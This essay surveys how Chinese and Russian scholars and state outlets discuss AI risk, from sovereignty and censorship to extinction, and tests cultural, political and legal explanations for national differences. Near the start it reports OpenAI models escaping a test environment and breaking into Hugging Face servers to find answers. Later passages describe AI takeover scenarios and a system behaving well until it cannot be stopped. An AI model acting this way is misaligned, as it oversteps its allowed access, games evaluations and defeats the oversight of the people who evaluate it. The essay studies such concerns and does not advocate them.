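A week later the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). Zhong describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment that month and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers. The essay explains Bostrom's paperclip example and cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control completely. It also includes the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people project their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong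 sides with those who call the risk real and blames it on the American preference for markets over safety. Zhong also faults the EU for regulating too strictly and rejects the idea of giving up AI development.

The journal itself went further on 16 November. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay published under the name Qing Yuan, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take the term for "explosion" more loosely, as a "burst", and some may regard the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

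The sentence on survival is a small part of the essay. Qing Yuan first discusses faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that misjudges a situation, and after that sentence turns to the gap between rich and poor countries, differences over values, and export controls. Qing Yuan recommends beginning cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and does not call for slowing AI development.

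It appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump, which suggests that the editors may have had foreign readers in mind. But they also published it in Chinese, and on 27 November *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the passage on survival on the journal's website. Because the passage went through a second edit, its wording was probably deliberate.

### How high loss of control ranks

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, probably the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered such an escape unlikely in the near term.

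Ranking risks by likelihood is a defensible use of a regulator's limited staff, but it means a rare disaster will always rank below a common nuisance, however many people the disaster would kill. People who accept Bostrom's argument would reply that severity should count for more, and that the work has to start years before the danger is close. Western governments face the same disagreement about how to weigh probability against harm.

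The ranking may already be out of date. It appeared before the Hugging Face break-in and Xi's speech, and in February 2026 CAICT extended its safety tests to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI. But official guidelines on responding to AI emergencies still mention such risks only briefly, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes. CAICT's tests are also voluntary, judging by the announcement that ChinAI translated, whereas the content rules are compulsory.

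### What scholars can publish

Chinese scholars are clearly able to write about extinction. Yao Xu and Zhang Ao put existential risk in the title of a journal article, and Zeng's newspaper conversation began with an international call to suspend work on superintelligence. In September 2026 the Global Times, a nationalist Communist Party newspaper, reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translates the article from a reprint in another state outlet.

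The same newspaper attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI down as a "Cold War" tactic. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Thorbecke's opinion column is mainly about the safety of Chinese AI. It mentions these reactions only in passing and doesn't establish that any Chinese scholar has suffered for being pessimistic. The reactions do suggest that a Chinese professor can say superintelligence might kill everyone, but would take a greater political risk by saying that Chinese companies should therefore stop building more capable models.

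Institutions have a similar effect. University presidents in China are generally party officials, and research priorities tend to follow national goals. Many articles on AI governance mainly explain government policy. For example, *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (2025), by Liu and Xu of a university school of Marxism, arranges AI risks under Xi's Global Security Initiative and calls the result a scientific plan for the world. Such articles are good evidence of the official position, but they reveal little about which dangers their writers would privately rank first.

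The strictest limit on what researchers can publish concerns the party. A mainland journal would be very unlikely to print an argument that the greatest danger from AI is surveillance and censorship by the Chinese state, although students at Peking University and Tsinghua ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first in a survey. Foreign readers can therefore infer almost nothing about researchers' views from the absence of that argument in Chinese journals.

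### No concern, or the same concern?

Existential risk is a concern in China, as shown by the technical papers, Zhao's essay, the warnings from Yao, Xue and Zeng, and successive government frameworks. Those who claim otherwise can fairly point out that the law and ethics literature tends to put loss of control late in a long list of risks, that the binding rules mostly regulate content, and that China has done far more about what chatbots say than about whether anyone could stop one.

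The opposite claim, that Chinese experts share the Western fear, is best supported by the technical work, where researchers in both countries run similar tests and get similar results. It poorly describes security scholars, who are more concerned with rival states, and doesn't account for critics such as Chen. It also depends on there being a single Western fear, but very few researchers in the London survey named existential risk as their main worry.

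Even Chinese experts who expect catastrophe may want different things from their Western counterparts. jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence, which would explain why their leaders discuss self-improving models so calmly. Tencent's chief AI scientist, for example, has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". If that suspicion is right, a Chinese engineer and an American one could agree that test results showed a model evading its controls, but only the American would see this as a step towards extinction.

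## Russian research: sovereignty, information security and dependence

Some Russian political scientists consider a foreign chatbot a security risk even when it does exactly what its developers intend. Sergei Volodenkov of Moscow State University wrote in 2024 that practically any AI agent trained in an "unfriendly" country could be a serious threat to Russian values once it communicates with people in Russia's digital space (quoted in Sokolov, Frolov and Babajanyan, *Leveraging AI Technologies in Politics*, 2025). Russia officially classes the United States, the EU countries and others that have joined sanctions as "unfriendly".

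Alignment research does not reduce this danger. Volodenkov would have more reason to worry if an American company learned to make its model follow the company's intentions perfectly.

### Why a foreign model counts as a threat

If schools in Kazan let pupils use an American chatbot for history homework, whatever the pupils type leaves the country, which was part of Bylevskiy's complaint about ChatGPT. The answers depend on texts and rules that a foreign company chose, so a question about Ukraine may produce a Western account, as Байша and Трофимов warned. The company or its government can also end the service. Losing access is not a hypothetical risk for Russian writers, because OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in Russia.

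Each of these problems has a different remedy. If the schools downloaded a foreign model and ran it on their own servers, the data would stay in Kazan and nobody abroad could switch the model off, but its answers about Ukraine would be the same. A model trained in Russia, such as GigaChat from Sber, a bank half owned by the state, would let Russian developers shape the answers, but they would still need chips made abroad.

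The argument about values is the hardest part to defend. Volodenkov judges a model by the country where it was trained instead of by its answers. An American model would be suspect even if it agreed with the Russian school textbook. Because China isn't on Russia's list of unfriendly countries, a Chinese model would not be suspect, although Chinese regulators require chatbots to respect "core socialist values".

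There is also little evidence of how foreign chatbots affect their users. Sokolov and colleagues say these chatbots endanger the Russian state because their answers influence public consciousness. For this they cite an article about Russia's place in world AI rankings, published in a journal's second issue of 2022 and so probably before ChatGPT came out. A direct test would give the same political questions to people using a foreign model, a Russian model or a search engine, and measure their opinions before and after.

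Sovereignty can also be an argument against censorship. In *New applications of artificial intelligence in elections*, Fedorov (2025), of the Financial University in Moscow, considers how language models could explain politics to voters and help election observers with routine work. Fedorov concludes that Russian developers should rethink their restrictions on political topics to protect the country's information space, probably because a voter whose question a Russian chatbot refuses to answer may ask a foreign one.

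### From the information security doctrine to sanctions

The Russian government made both parts of this argument before capable chatbots existed. It adopted its first information security doctrine in 2000 and replaced it in December 2016. The 2016 doctrine warned that foreign information influence, aimed especially at young people, was meant to erode traditional Russian spiritual and moral values. It also warned that industry relied heavily on foreign electronics and software, which made the country's development dependent on other states' geopolitical interests.

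A foreign language model combines two worries that processors and television raise separately. Foreign processors may never arrive, and foreign television channels may broadcast political views on subjects such as Crimea. If a hospital uses a foreign model to write its records and its patients use it to follow the news, both halves of the doctrine apply to one product. The broad Russian sense of "information security" made it easy for officials and scholars to treat the product as a single problem.

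Sanctions after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made Russia's dependence on foreign technology, until then a predicted problem, a daily one. Ignatov and Kerimi (2025) report in *Russia’s securitised approach to AI sovereignty* that the country designs its own processors but relies mainly on foreign factories to make them. It had six machines in the TOP500 list of supercomputers, the highest of which ranked 75th. Russia's digital ministry reported that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and only 10,000 returned, though another estimate puts the outflow for 2022 and 2023 at little more than 20,000.

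The sanctions strengthened the case for Russian AI but also made it harder to build. Planned spending on applied research also falls, from 458 billion roubles in 2024 to 260 billion in 2026, a cut of 43 percent before inflation.

### How researchers study the policy

Ignatov and Kerimi use the theory of *securitisation*, which explains how an issue comes to be treated as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. In their version, a government completes the process when it tells the public that something is under threat, demands extraordinary measures to protect it, and justifies breaking established rules. Their example is the American "war on terror".

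They apply this to eight things a country needs for sovereignty over AI:

- data governance
- governance of algorithms
- computing capacity
- internet connections
- electricity
- a digitally literate population
- cybersecurity
- suitable regulation

They conclude that six of the eight areas were fully securitised by early 2025, and they expect the other two, algorithms and regulation, to follow. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) and media regulator, Roskomnadzor, have large roles in several of those six.

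That conclusion is stronger than some of the evidence. Ignatov and Kerimi show that officials call a stable electricity supply a matter of national security, which meets the first condition but not the other two. On digital literacy, they describe degree courses and numbers of graduates but hardly mention a threat. They are more convincing on data, citing frequent reports in independent media that Russian platforms such as the social network VK hand over users' data after a telephone call from the security services, although the law requires a court's permission.

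Pomozova and Litvak (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, treat AI ethics as a field of international rivalry. They find nearly the same principles, including safety, transparency and human rights, in American, EU, Chinese and Russian policy documents. They argue that the shared wording hides different goals, and that whoever defines "ethical AI" gains influence over everyone else. They describe Russia's own ethical rules as late and mostly reactive, and advise forming "ethical coalitions" with countries that hold similar values.

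Pomozova and Litvak report no procedure for choosing or coding the documents, so another reader could reach a different conclusion from the same texts. They also argue that Western efforts at inclusion distort data, and that Russia could gain an advantage by being wary of ideology. Their argument assumes that Russian data and rules are less ideological, but they don't test this. Fedorov's complaint about restrictions on political topics gives some reason to doubt the assumption.

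They take discrimination seriously, however. They cite an experiment in which ChatGPT denied that any group was worse at mathematics, but refused to answer a mathematical question when told to play a Black person. They also cite genetic risk scores that work badly for patients of African descent because the data come mainly from white Europeans.

In *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI*, Ramich, Potemkina and Demina (2026), from RUDN University in Moscow, contrast a "liberal" model of AI governance, which they attribute to the United States and the EU, with a "state-centric" Chinese one. They counted keywords in official documents from 2017 to 2025, including papers from two international organisations, and concluded that every model is moving towards sovereignty and security.

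The EU figures suggest a growing emphasis on sovereignty. "Technological sovereignty" or "digital sovereignty" does not appear in the documents from 2018 and 2019, but appears ten times in two documents from 2025. In the Chinese figures, by contrast, mentions of "national security" fall from eight in 2017 to one in 2025, and mentions of "control" fall from 30 to three. The list of American keywords contains neither "sovereignty" nor "national security", so it could not have revealed a shift towards them.

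The word counts also depend on each document's length and genre. "Ethical" appears 91 times in the EU's 2019 document and only seven times in the two from 2025, but the first is a set of ethics guidelines and the others are industrial plans. Ramich and colleagues also report 37 mentions of "secure" in American documents from 2022 and 2023, but their table gives that total for "safety". This may be a slip, since Russian has one word for both. The study includes no Russian policy documents, so it shows only how three Russian scholars see other governments.

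### What Russians say when asked

Sokolov and colleagues, at Yaroslavl State University, come closest to asking Russian experts directly which AI risks they take seriously. In August and September 2024 they interviewed 32 academics, IT specialists, officials and people who introduce digital technology, from seven regions. They also held five focus groups, each with ten members of the public. They asked open-ended questions about AI in politics.

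The threats they list at the end would look familiar in most countries:

- AI takes over some people's work.
- People stop thinking critically and accept whatever the machine produces.
- Companies or others use personal data to build profiles of users.
- Someone trains AI on distorted information to manipulate opinion.
- Russia finds it hard to build its own AI because so much depends on foreign developers.

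Most of the focus-group participants mentioned jobs. One middle-aged woman said it was unpleasant that software came from abroad, because "they" might be able to influence Russians. Some experts said, partly as a joke, that a future like the one in *The Terminator* was possible, while others thought the technology had already reached its limits.

The researchers don't say how many of the 32 experts raised each threat, and they group academics with officials, so the results don't show which threats academics raised most often. Dependence is one of several concerns in the interviews, but it dominates Volodenkov's argument. This may be because Volodenkov, a political scientist, chose to write about sovereignty, while the experts were asked an open question and could raise other threats, such as unemployment.

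Masloboev and Tsygichko (2025) cover a similarly broad range of risks in a security journal paper, *Trend Analysis in the Artificial Intelligence Impact on Geopolitics and Security*. They list nine threats, based on published sources and their own expert judgement. The list begins with cyberterrorism against power, transport and finance, followed by disinformation that divides society. Discrimination is fifth and privacy sixth. The seventh includes both loss of sovereignty through foreign technology and the gap between rich and poor countries. They mention accidents with autonomous weapons, but an AI that escapes human control altogether is not among the nine.

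### Existential risk in Russian

Russian scholars also write about human extinction. Semenov's 2023 review *Искусственный интеллект в обществе*, published in the Russian Academy of Sciences' journal *Доклады*, reproduces in English the 22-word American statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and adds a Russian translation. Semenov, a mathematician and member of the Academy, called such warnings unprecedented because they came from industry leaders instead of outside alarmists. The review also covers the 2023 pause letter and the EU's draft AI Act in detail.

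Semenov's own proposal addresses a different danger, a flood of plausible but false text that makes real knowledge hard to find. He wants to store verified papers, data and textbooks in an "Ark" at Moscow State University. Department heads, journal editors and other senior academics would vouch for the material, and the public would have access through an online encyclopedia written by people.

The Ark could help a student check a quotation that a chatbot had invented, but it would not stop a system that had escaped human control. It would be only as reliable as the people who choose its contents, and they would have a reason to leave out a subject if the law made it dangerous to discuss.

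In the Russian Foundation for Basic Research Journal (2026), Vladimir Ivanov, an economist on the Academy's governing Presidium, and the mathematician Georgy Malinetsky describe a darker future in which people first teach AI, then learn alongside it, and finally lose the strategic advantage. AI could then turn people into servants or slaves, they write, if it still needed them. They expect some people to help it seize power, because there are always people who join the winning side.

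They approach this as a problem in risk management. The expected value of a project is

S = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each x is the gain or loss it brings. Ivanov and Malinetsky complain that managers tend to leave out the worst outcomes because they seem too unlikely. Suppose a project has a 99 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 1 percent chance of losing 5,000. Its expected value is 9.9 − 50, or about −40, but a manager who ignores the disaster will think it is worth about 10.

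The result depends on the probability. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, the same project would be worth almost 10. Ivanov and Malinetsky give no probability for an AI takeover, and the graph that illustrates it plots human and machine IQ without data. Their argument is therefore a reason to estimate the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is large.

They also argue that neural networks are unreliable. Programmers can in principle find and fix every mistake in ordinary code, but they can't correct a particular error in a neural network the same way, because nobody writes its connections by hand. They compare this unreliability to solving z³ = 1 by Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step until it reaches one of three solutions. Near the boundaries between the regions of starting guesses that lead to each solution, a tiny change in the first guess can lead to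 a different solution. A small change to an image can likewise make a network misclassify it. This analogy doesn't show how often networks fail.

They propose giving AI a narrow, clearly defined set of tasks. They also say that AI can become humanity's master only if people allow it. Bostrom would reply that people may not notice that they are allowing this, since a capable system has reasons to behave well until nobody can stop it.

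Russian philosophers have used Bostrom's work more directly. *"Digital Humanism" as a Way to Overcome the Existential Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Belobragina, 2025) begins with Bostrom's definition of existential risk, then describes four dangers of superintelligence: it could copy itself, improve suddenly, choose its own goals and think in ways that people cannot predict.

Belobragina also sets out Stuart Russell's three principles for safer machines. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about them, and it should learn them mainly from what people do. The uncertainty is meant to keep the machine cautious. For example, a household robot that isn't sure whether its owner wants old letters thrown away has a reason to ask first.

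Belobragina favours *digital humanism*, a movement whose 2019 Vienna manifesto calls on people to shape technology according to human values instead of letting technology shape them. Researchers would study which values matter to people today and use the results as a basis for ethical algorithms. This addresses whose values a machine should follow, but not how to make a superintelligence keep following them. It is also politically difficult, especially in Russia, where a survey might find values different from those in the president's 2022 decree on traditional values, and developers would then have to choose between them.

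The article's main ideas come from Oxford, California, Germany and Austria, which shows that political isolation has not cut Russian philosophy off from foreign work on AI.

### Writers outside the Russian journals

Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher who has written about the end of humanity since the 2000s, publishes in Russian and English and has translated work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky into Russian. With the American engineer David Denkenberger, he classified several dozen ways in which AI could cause a global catastrophe, sorted partly by how advanced the AI is. A fairly simple system might help someone make a virus, while a far more capable one might take over the world and then pursue a badly chosen goal. The article appeared in English in *AI & Society*, so it belongs to the Russian research community's work but not to the Russian-language literature.

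Volunteers have also translated many of Yudkowsky's essays for a Russian version of the rationalist forum LessWrong. In 2018, Russian readers crowdfunded more than 20,000 copies of his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The crowdfunding is better evidence of interest in his way of thinking than of fear of AI, but it shows an audience that a search of academic journals would miss.

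### Nobody has counted the topics

No one seems to have published a count of how often articles in the Russian index on eLIBRARY discuss each AI risk. The Higher School of Economics survey counts AI papers in Scopus but does not sort them by risk. Fedorov cites two reviews of Russian scholarship that come closer, but judging by their titles, one covers sovereignty in digital communication and the other covers the digitalisation of politics, so neither covers AI risk as a whole. The belief that sovereignty dominates Russian writing on AI risk therefore rests on reading articles rather than counting them, and it may overstate the theme's prominence if readers found those articles by searching for "sovereignty".

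The journal issue that contains Ivanov and Malinetsky's article illustrates the problem. The issue is about digital sovereignty, and only one of the 12 articles after the introduction has "artificial intelligence" in its title. That article raises the possibility that machines may enslave people, but a researcher who classified papers by the issue's theme would count it as evidence of concern about sovereignty.

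The six texts below come from several disciplines. They are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how common each topic is in Russian research, but they suggest what to look for in a proper count.

| Text | Field | Foreign dependence | AI escaping human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov and colleagues | Political science | One of five main threats | Some experts half-jokingly allow for it |
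| Pomozova and Litvak | International relations | Want enough national research to avoid it | A possible reason for common rules |
| Masloboev and Tsygichko | Systems analysis | Part of one of nine threats | Not among the nine |
| Semenov | Mathematics and education | Touches on "digital colonialism" | Relays foreign warnings |
| Ivanov and Malinetsky | Economics and applied mathematics | Favour Russian-built models | Describe a takeover |
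| Belobragina | Philosophy | Not a main theme | Main subject |

The political scientists and security specialists focus more on dependence, while the philosopher and mathematicians focus more on catastrophe. If that held in a larger sample, Russia's reputation for worrying about sovereignty might partly reflect which Russian disciplines foreigners read.

A small team could find out by searching eLIBRARY for articles from 2023 to 2025 with "искусственный интеллект" (artificial intelligence) and either "риски" (risks) or "угрозы" (threats) in the abstract, then drawing 100 at random from each of several disciplines. Many Russian articles carry a code from the state's subject classification, which would make them easier to sort by discipline. Two people should read each article and record every danger it discusses.

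### Money, isolation and the law

The state pays for much of this research and sometimes sets its subject. Sokolov and colleagues worked under a government assignment called "Political problems of value-based artificial intelligence", so the state had approved the focus on values before they interviewed anyone. Masloboev and Tsygichko also worked under a state assignment. The number of papers on a subject therefore partly reflects what the ministry wanted to fund. State funding doesn't make the findings false, and people in the Yaroslavl study still talked about jobs.

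Russian academics also have less reason to write for foreigners than before. In 2022 the government suspended rules rewarding publication in journals indexed by Web of Science and Scopus, and the companies behind both indexes withdrew from Russia. A Russian computer scientist who emigrated that year may still work on AI safety, but their papers now count toward another country's total. Weaker incentives to publish abroad and emigration could make the remaining literature seem more inward-looking and political, even if no researcher changed their mind.

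Extinction from AI is a fairly safe subject for Russian scholars. In 2023 Vladimir Putin compared the possible threat from AI to that from nuclear technology, according to Ignatov and Kerimi. Pomozova and Litvak report that he also said that year that nobody could ban AI and that Russia should become one of the best places in the world to develop it. Scholars who warn of superintelligence and call for more Russian AI can therefore cite him in support of both positions.

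The war is a much more dangerous subject. Since March 2022, people in Russia have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the authorities call false information about the armed forces. A Russian scholar can safely show that ChatGPT repeats Western accounts of Ukraine, but would take a serious risk by showing that a Russian model repeats the government's account.

Some papers do criticise state power in general terms. Sokolov and colleagues list "digital autocracies" among the risks of AI. Ivanov and Malinetsky warn of "hypercontrol", in which the authorities rate citizens using their purchases, social media and camera footage, citing an article about China for how this works. They even mention mathematical methods for detecting election fraud, and say that government bodies were very interested in them but have not yet used them.

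Ignatov and Kerimi, who published in English in a South African journal, were more direct about Russia's security services, although Ignatov works at a presidential academy in Moscow. Masloboev and Tsygichko, writing in Russian, cite the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid to show how vulnerable infrastructure is, but don't say who carried them out. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a hacking campaign that included those attacks.

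## Testing the explanations for the differences

Russian mathematicians and Russian political scientists seem to worry about different dangers, although they share a language, a government and a set of laws. National culture can't explain that difference, but it is the first explanation many people give when researchers in two countries disagree, followed by state control, law, self-interest and distance from the newest models. These explanations predict different things, so real cases can count for or against them. However, few cases test one explanation alone, because several causes usually change together.

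### Confucian harmony and cyberpunk

The best-known cultural account, *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021), compares the principles of a Chinese government expert committee with those of the European Commission's expert group on AI. As Jiang summarises the argument, the Chinese principles reflect a Confucian ideal of virtuous government and social harmony. They assume that people trust the state to guide technology, so they mostly encourage good conduct. The European principles reflect Enlightenment ideas about protecting individuals from the state, and cyberpunk, a genre of science fiction about sinister corporations and invasive machines. They assume distrust, so they mostly set prohibitions. Jiang calls the Chinese vision utopian and the European one dystopian.

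Cai and Yin (2025), in *Cultural and Ethical Foundations of AI Governance Divergence*, draw a similar contrast between Confucian ethics and liberalism. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* extends the argument to extinction. It attributes the relative lack of panic in the East to traditions that don't place humans at the centre of the world, and argues that because Daoist stories are full of immortals, a superhuman machine would be just another superior being.

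If these accounts are right, Chinese scholars should care less than Europeans about privacy and less than Americans about extinction. Countries that share China's Confucian heritage should also resemble it, whatever their form of government. *My Boss the Computer*, a 2021 survey of international students, gives some support to this last prediction. It found that students from three East Asian countries were more willing than Europeans and North Americans to accept AI managers. The three countries have different political systems, which makes a shared heritage a plausible cause. But students' attitudes toward AI managers are weak evidence of what academics study.

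The prediction about privacy fails. Zhu coded 262 Chinese articles on AI ethics published up to 2020, and privacy came up most often, in 99 of them. Equality came up in 95, threats to human agency in 88, and security in only 50. Zhu also found that Chinese scholars disagree about the heritage itself, with some defending a human-centred ethics and others rejecting it as foreign to Eastern thought.

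The prediction about extinction also fits the evidence poorly. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers educated in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction than those educated in Europe or North America. Yi Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, which call for "symbiosis" between humans and AI, an idea that Zhu traces to the Chinese philosophy of harmony. In a briefing that MIRI quotes, Zeng also told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Japan is hard to reconcile with the argument about science fiction, because it shares much of China's Confucian heritage but produced *Akira* and *Ghost in the Shell*, two of the most famous works of cyberpunk.

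The Noema essay also says that many Chinese philosophers are calm about AI because they don't expect machines to exceed human intelligence. That reason has little to do with Daoism, and an American with the same doubt would be just as calm.

More seriously, the cultural account can explain almost any result. Jiang attributes the Chinese papers' emphasis on security to Confucian concern for social stability. When the same literature began paying more attention to privacy, transparency and fairness, Jiang attributes the change to the goal of a harmonious society, which protects people's rights. If more attention to either security or individual rights confirms the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it.

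Before reading the papers, researchers could make the cultural theory testable by committing to a prediction that could prove wrong. Taiwan would be a good test case because it shares the mainland's written language and Confucian heritage but not its censorship. If Taiwanese and mainland scholars had similar priorities, and both differed from Europeans in the same discipline, culture would look much more important as an explanation.

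Where Chinese people are more optimistic about AI, national history rather than Confucian harmony may be the reason. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* points to the memory of the "Century of Humiliation", when foreign powers dominated China. When the US commerce secretary spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, the remark recalled the Opium Wars. If this explanation is right, optimism might fade once China no longer felt behind, whereas the Confucian explanation gives no reason to expect that.

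### What governments fund and forbid

Governments can pay for research on one danger and punish people for writing about another. If this is the main cause of the national differences, we would expect scholars to change topics when policy changes and to avoid criticizing the state itself.

Policy changes faster than culture. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which Chinese leaders have emphasised control or growth depending on how they saw the country's technology and economy. In Russia, where officials treat most aspects of AI as matters of national security, the state has funded some of the research on AI and Russian values.

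The scandals that Chinese scholars discuss may show the effect of censorship. In Zhu's sample, the most common examples of unethical AI came from Google (41), Facebook (32) and Microsoft (21). ByteDance, the highest-ranked Chinese company, had eight. The sample included very little on the government's own facial recognition and social credit systems. Zhu suggests that authors may avoid domestic controversy or that journals may reject articles about it. Zhu also quotes a Tsinghua law professor who wrote, in an article that censors later removed, that intellectuals who criticise society are no longer very welcome.

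The figures on companies have a more innocent explanation too. Of the Google examples, 28 concern AlphaGo, the famous program that beat the world's best Go players. European articles probably also mention Google more often than any European company, and counting those mentions would show how unusual the Chinese pattern is. The silence about government surveillance is harder to explain innocently.

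Chinese scientists began warning about catastrophe before their leaders did, so state direction does not explain why they started. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese laboratory and has briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote the paper that called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion. According to Sheehan, it was then unclear whether such concerns had reached the government, and the top leadership endorsed the principle of keeping AI under human control only in October 2023. The government could have stopped Gao from publishing, but it apparently didn't give him the idea. State control therefore seems to explain what scholars leave out better than it explains what they worry about.

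Total spending on research and development is a weaker influence than one might expect. *A survey of AI ethics in business literature* covers 237 authors who published between 2000 and 2021. Of these, 57 worked in the United States and 126 in Europe, with at most 93 in the EU after excluding British and Swiss authors. In 2020 the United States spent $664 billion on research and development and the EU spent $385 billion, so the EU had about one author for every $4 billion and the United States had one for every $12 billion.

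Budgets that also pay for drugs and fighter jets are weak evidence of how much grant money goes to AI ethics. A small amount of money aimed at one subject can matter far more, as it did when philanthropists helped build the field of existential risk.

### Laws that give scholars work

A vague phrase in the GDPR can give several law professors years of research to do, and companies that have to comply will hire their students. This is a convincing explanation of why European universities produce so much research on privacy and automated decisions. If it is right, such research should grow after a law passes and be scarcer in countries without one.

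The timing of laws doesn't always fit the differences they are supposed to explain. The survey of business literature ends in 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so the Act cannot have caused Europe's lead, though the GDPR may have contributed. China's legislature passed a comprehensive privacy law in August 2021, after privacy had come first in Zhu's sample. But a draft was public by October 2020, and 289 of the 328 articles that Zhu's search found were from 2020, so the coming law may have prompted some of them.

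Chinese scholars may also have taken their research questions from European law. In Zhu's sample, 43 articles cited the GDPR and 40 cited the EU's ethics guidelines, but only 21 cited the Chinese government's main principles for AI. European rules evidently influence research in countries where they don't apply. Law is therefore a good explanation for why scholars study privacy, but a weaker one for why countries differ.

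### Risks that suit the people who name them

Dong asks why AI doesn't unite rival countries if the danger is really existential. Experts from these countries agree at one conference after another that AI threatens everyone, and then their countries go back to competing.

Dong argues that defining the danger has become part of the competition. Physicists can measure a nuclear weapon's blast and radiation, but nobody can yet prove to everyone's satisfaction whether AI's greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by machines. Each power can therefore promote the risk that suits it. When Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, they draw attention to Silicon Valley and make its companies essential to any solution. Europe's focus on ethics extends its expertise in regulating data, and China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance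 of the subject.

Dong applies the same reasoning to companies and professions. OpenAI emphasises alignment, one of its research strengths, and economists warn about the labour market.

Pomozova and Litvak go further and recommend the practice. Their "ethical coalitions" are meant to give Russia influence over AI ethics even though it is well behind in AI itself.

If Dong is right, people should rarely promote a risk whose remedy would hurt their own side. But according to Sheehan, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote the 2023 paper that called on major technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. That would be a heavy burden for Chinese companies trying to catch up.

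American behaviour doesn't fit the theory neatly either. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the fear of losing to China, which is an argument for building AI faster. Singer and colleagues observe that by mid-2025 the US government was emphasising AI's opportunities over its safety. If warning of existential risk best served American interests, one would expect Washington to have done it more consistently. Dong could correctly reply that American companies have different interests. But if the theory gives every country, company and profession its own interest, almost any warning will suit somebody, and the theory becomes as hard to refute as the Confucian one.

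A self-serving claim may still be true. A company that sells locks benefits when people fear burglars, but you would check crime figures to find out whether burglary is rising. Dong accepts this, writing that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and still recommends technical research and contingency plans. Knowing who gains from a warning is a reason to check it carefully and to give extra weight to people who warn against their own interest.

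### Who sees the newest models

Researchers who work close to frontier models may worry more because they see surprising abilities first. The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) give this explanation some support. People who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, and one said that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Several Europeans, especially from Germany and Britain, described similar doubts at home, which a doctoral student contrasted with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". The comparison is speculative, as the study acknowledges, because it rests on few interviews and on second-hand remarks about China.

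Timing also supports the idea. Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared. In May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* described AI safety as suddenly back on the US-China agenda because of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Surveys do not show the expected difference between companies and universities. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction, 5 percent. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. Sheehan reports that university groups in China had produced much of the country's safety research by 2024, and its leading AI companies relatively little. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also reached their conclusions about AI risk long before anyone had built a capable language model.

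These comparisons are crude, because "industry" includes people who write ad-targeting software. A better test would compare employees of one AI company who can use its unreleased models with colleagues who can't.

### Disciplines and borrowed ideas

Comparing scientists with humanities scholars in the same country holds culture, law and government roughly constant. Zhu's sample doesn't allow this comparison, because only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences. Its findings on Chinese views of AI ethics therefore reflect almost entirely the views of philosophers and social scientists. Gender made little difference, since men and women had the same three main concerns.

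Jiang's results partly count against discipline as an explanation, because scientists and social scientists raised similar issues in both China and the EU. But all the papers came from searches for AI ethics, and an engineer who writes about ethics may have more in common with philosophers than with other engineers. The English-language ethics and safety conferences differ from each other much more than the disciplines in Jiang do, because researchers at those conferences have already chosen a field.

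Foreign books and conferences also influence which risks scholars worry about. Mao and Shi-Kupfer's *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (2021) examined posts on the platform WeChat. About two thirds of the writers cited American or European sources, and the frequently cited books included Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* argues that the Chinese state has no coherent account of its own about transformative AI, which leaves room for Western ideas. Chinese academics and journalists follow foreign debates and can pass what they learn to regulators.

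This explanation accounts better for why countries become more alike than for why they differ. Differences can still arise if an idea comes with funding in one country and without it in another. Russian volunteers translated Yudkowsky's essays, but no well-known Russian counterpart to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute followed, perhaps because nobody was offering salaries.

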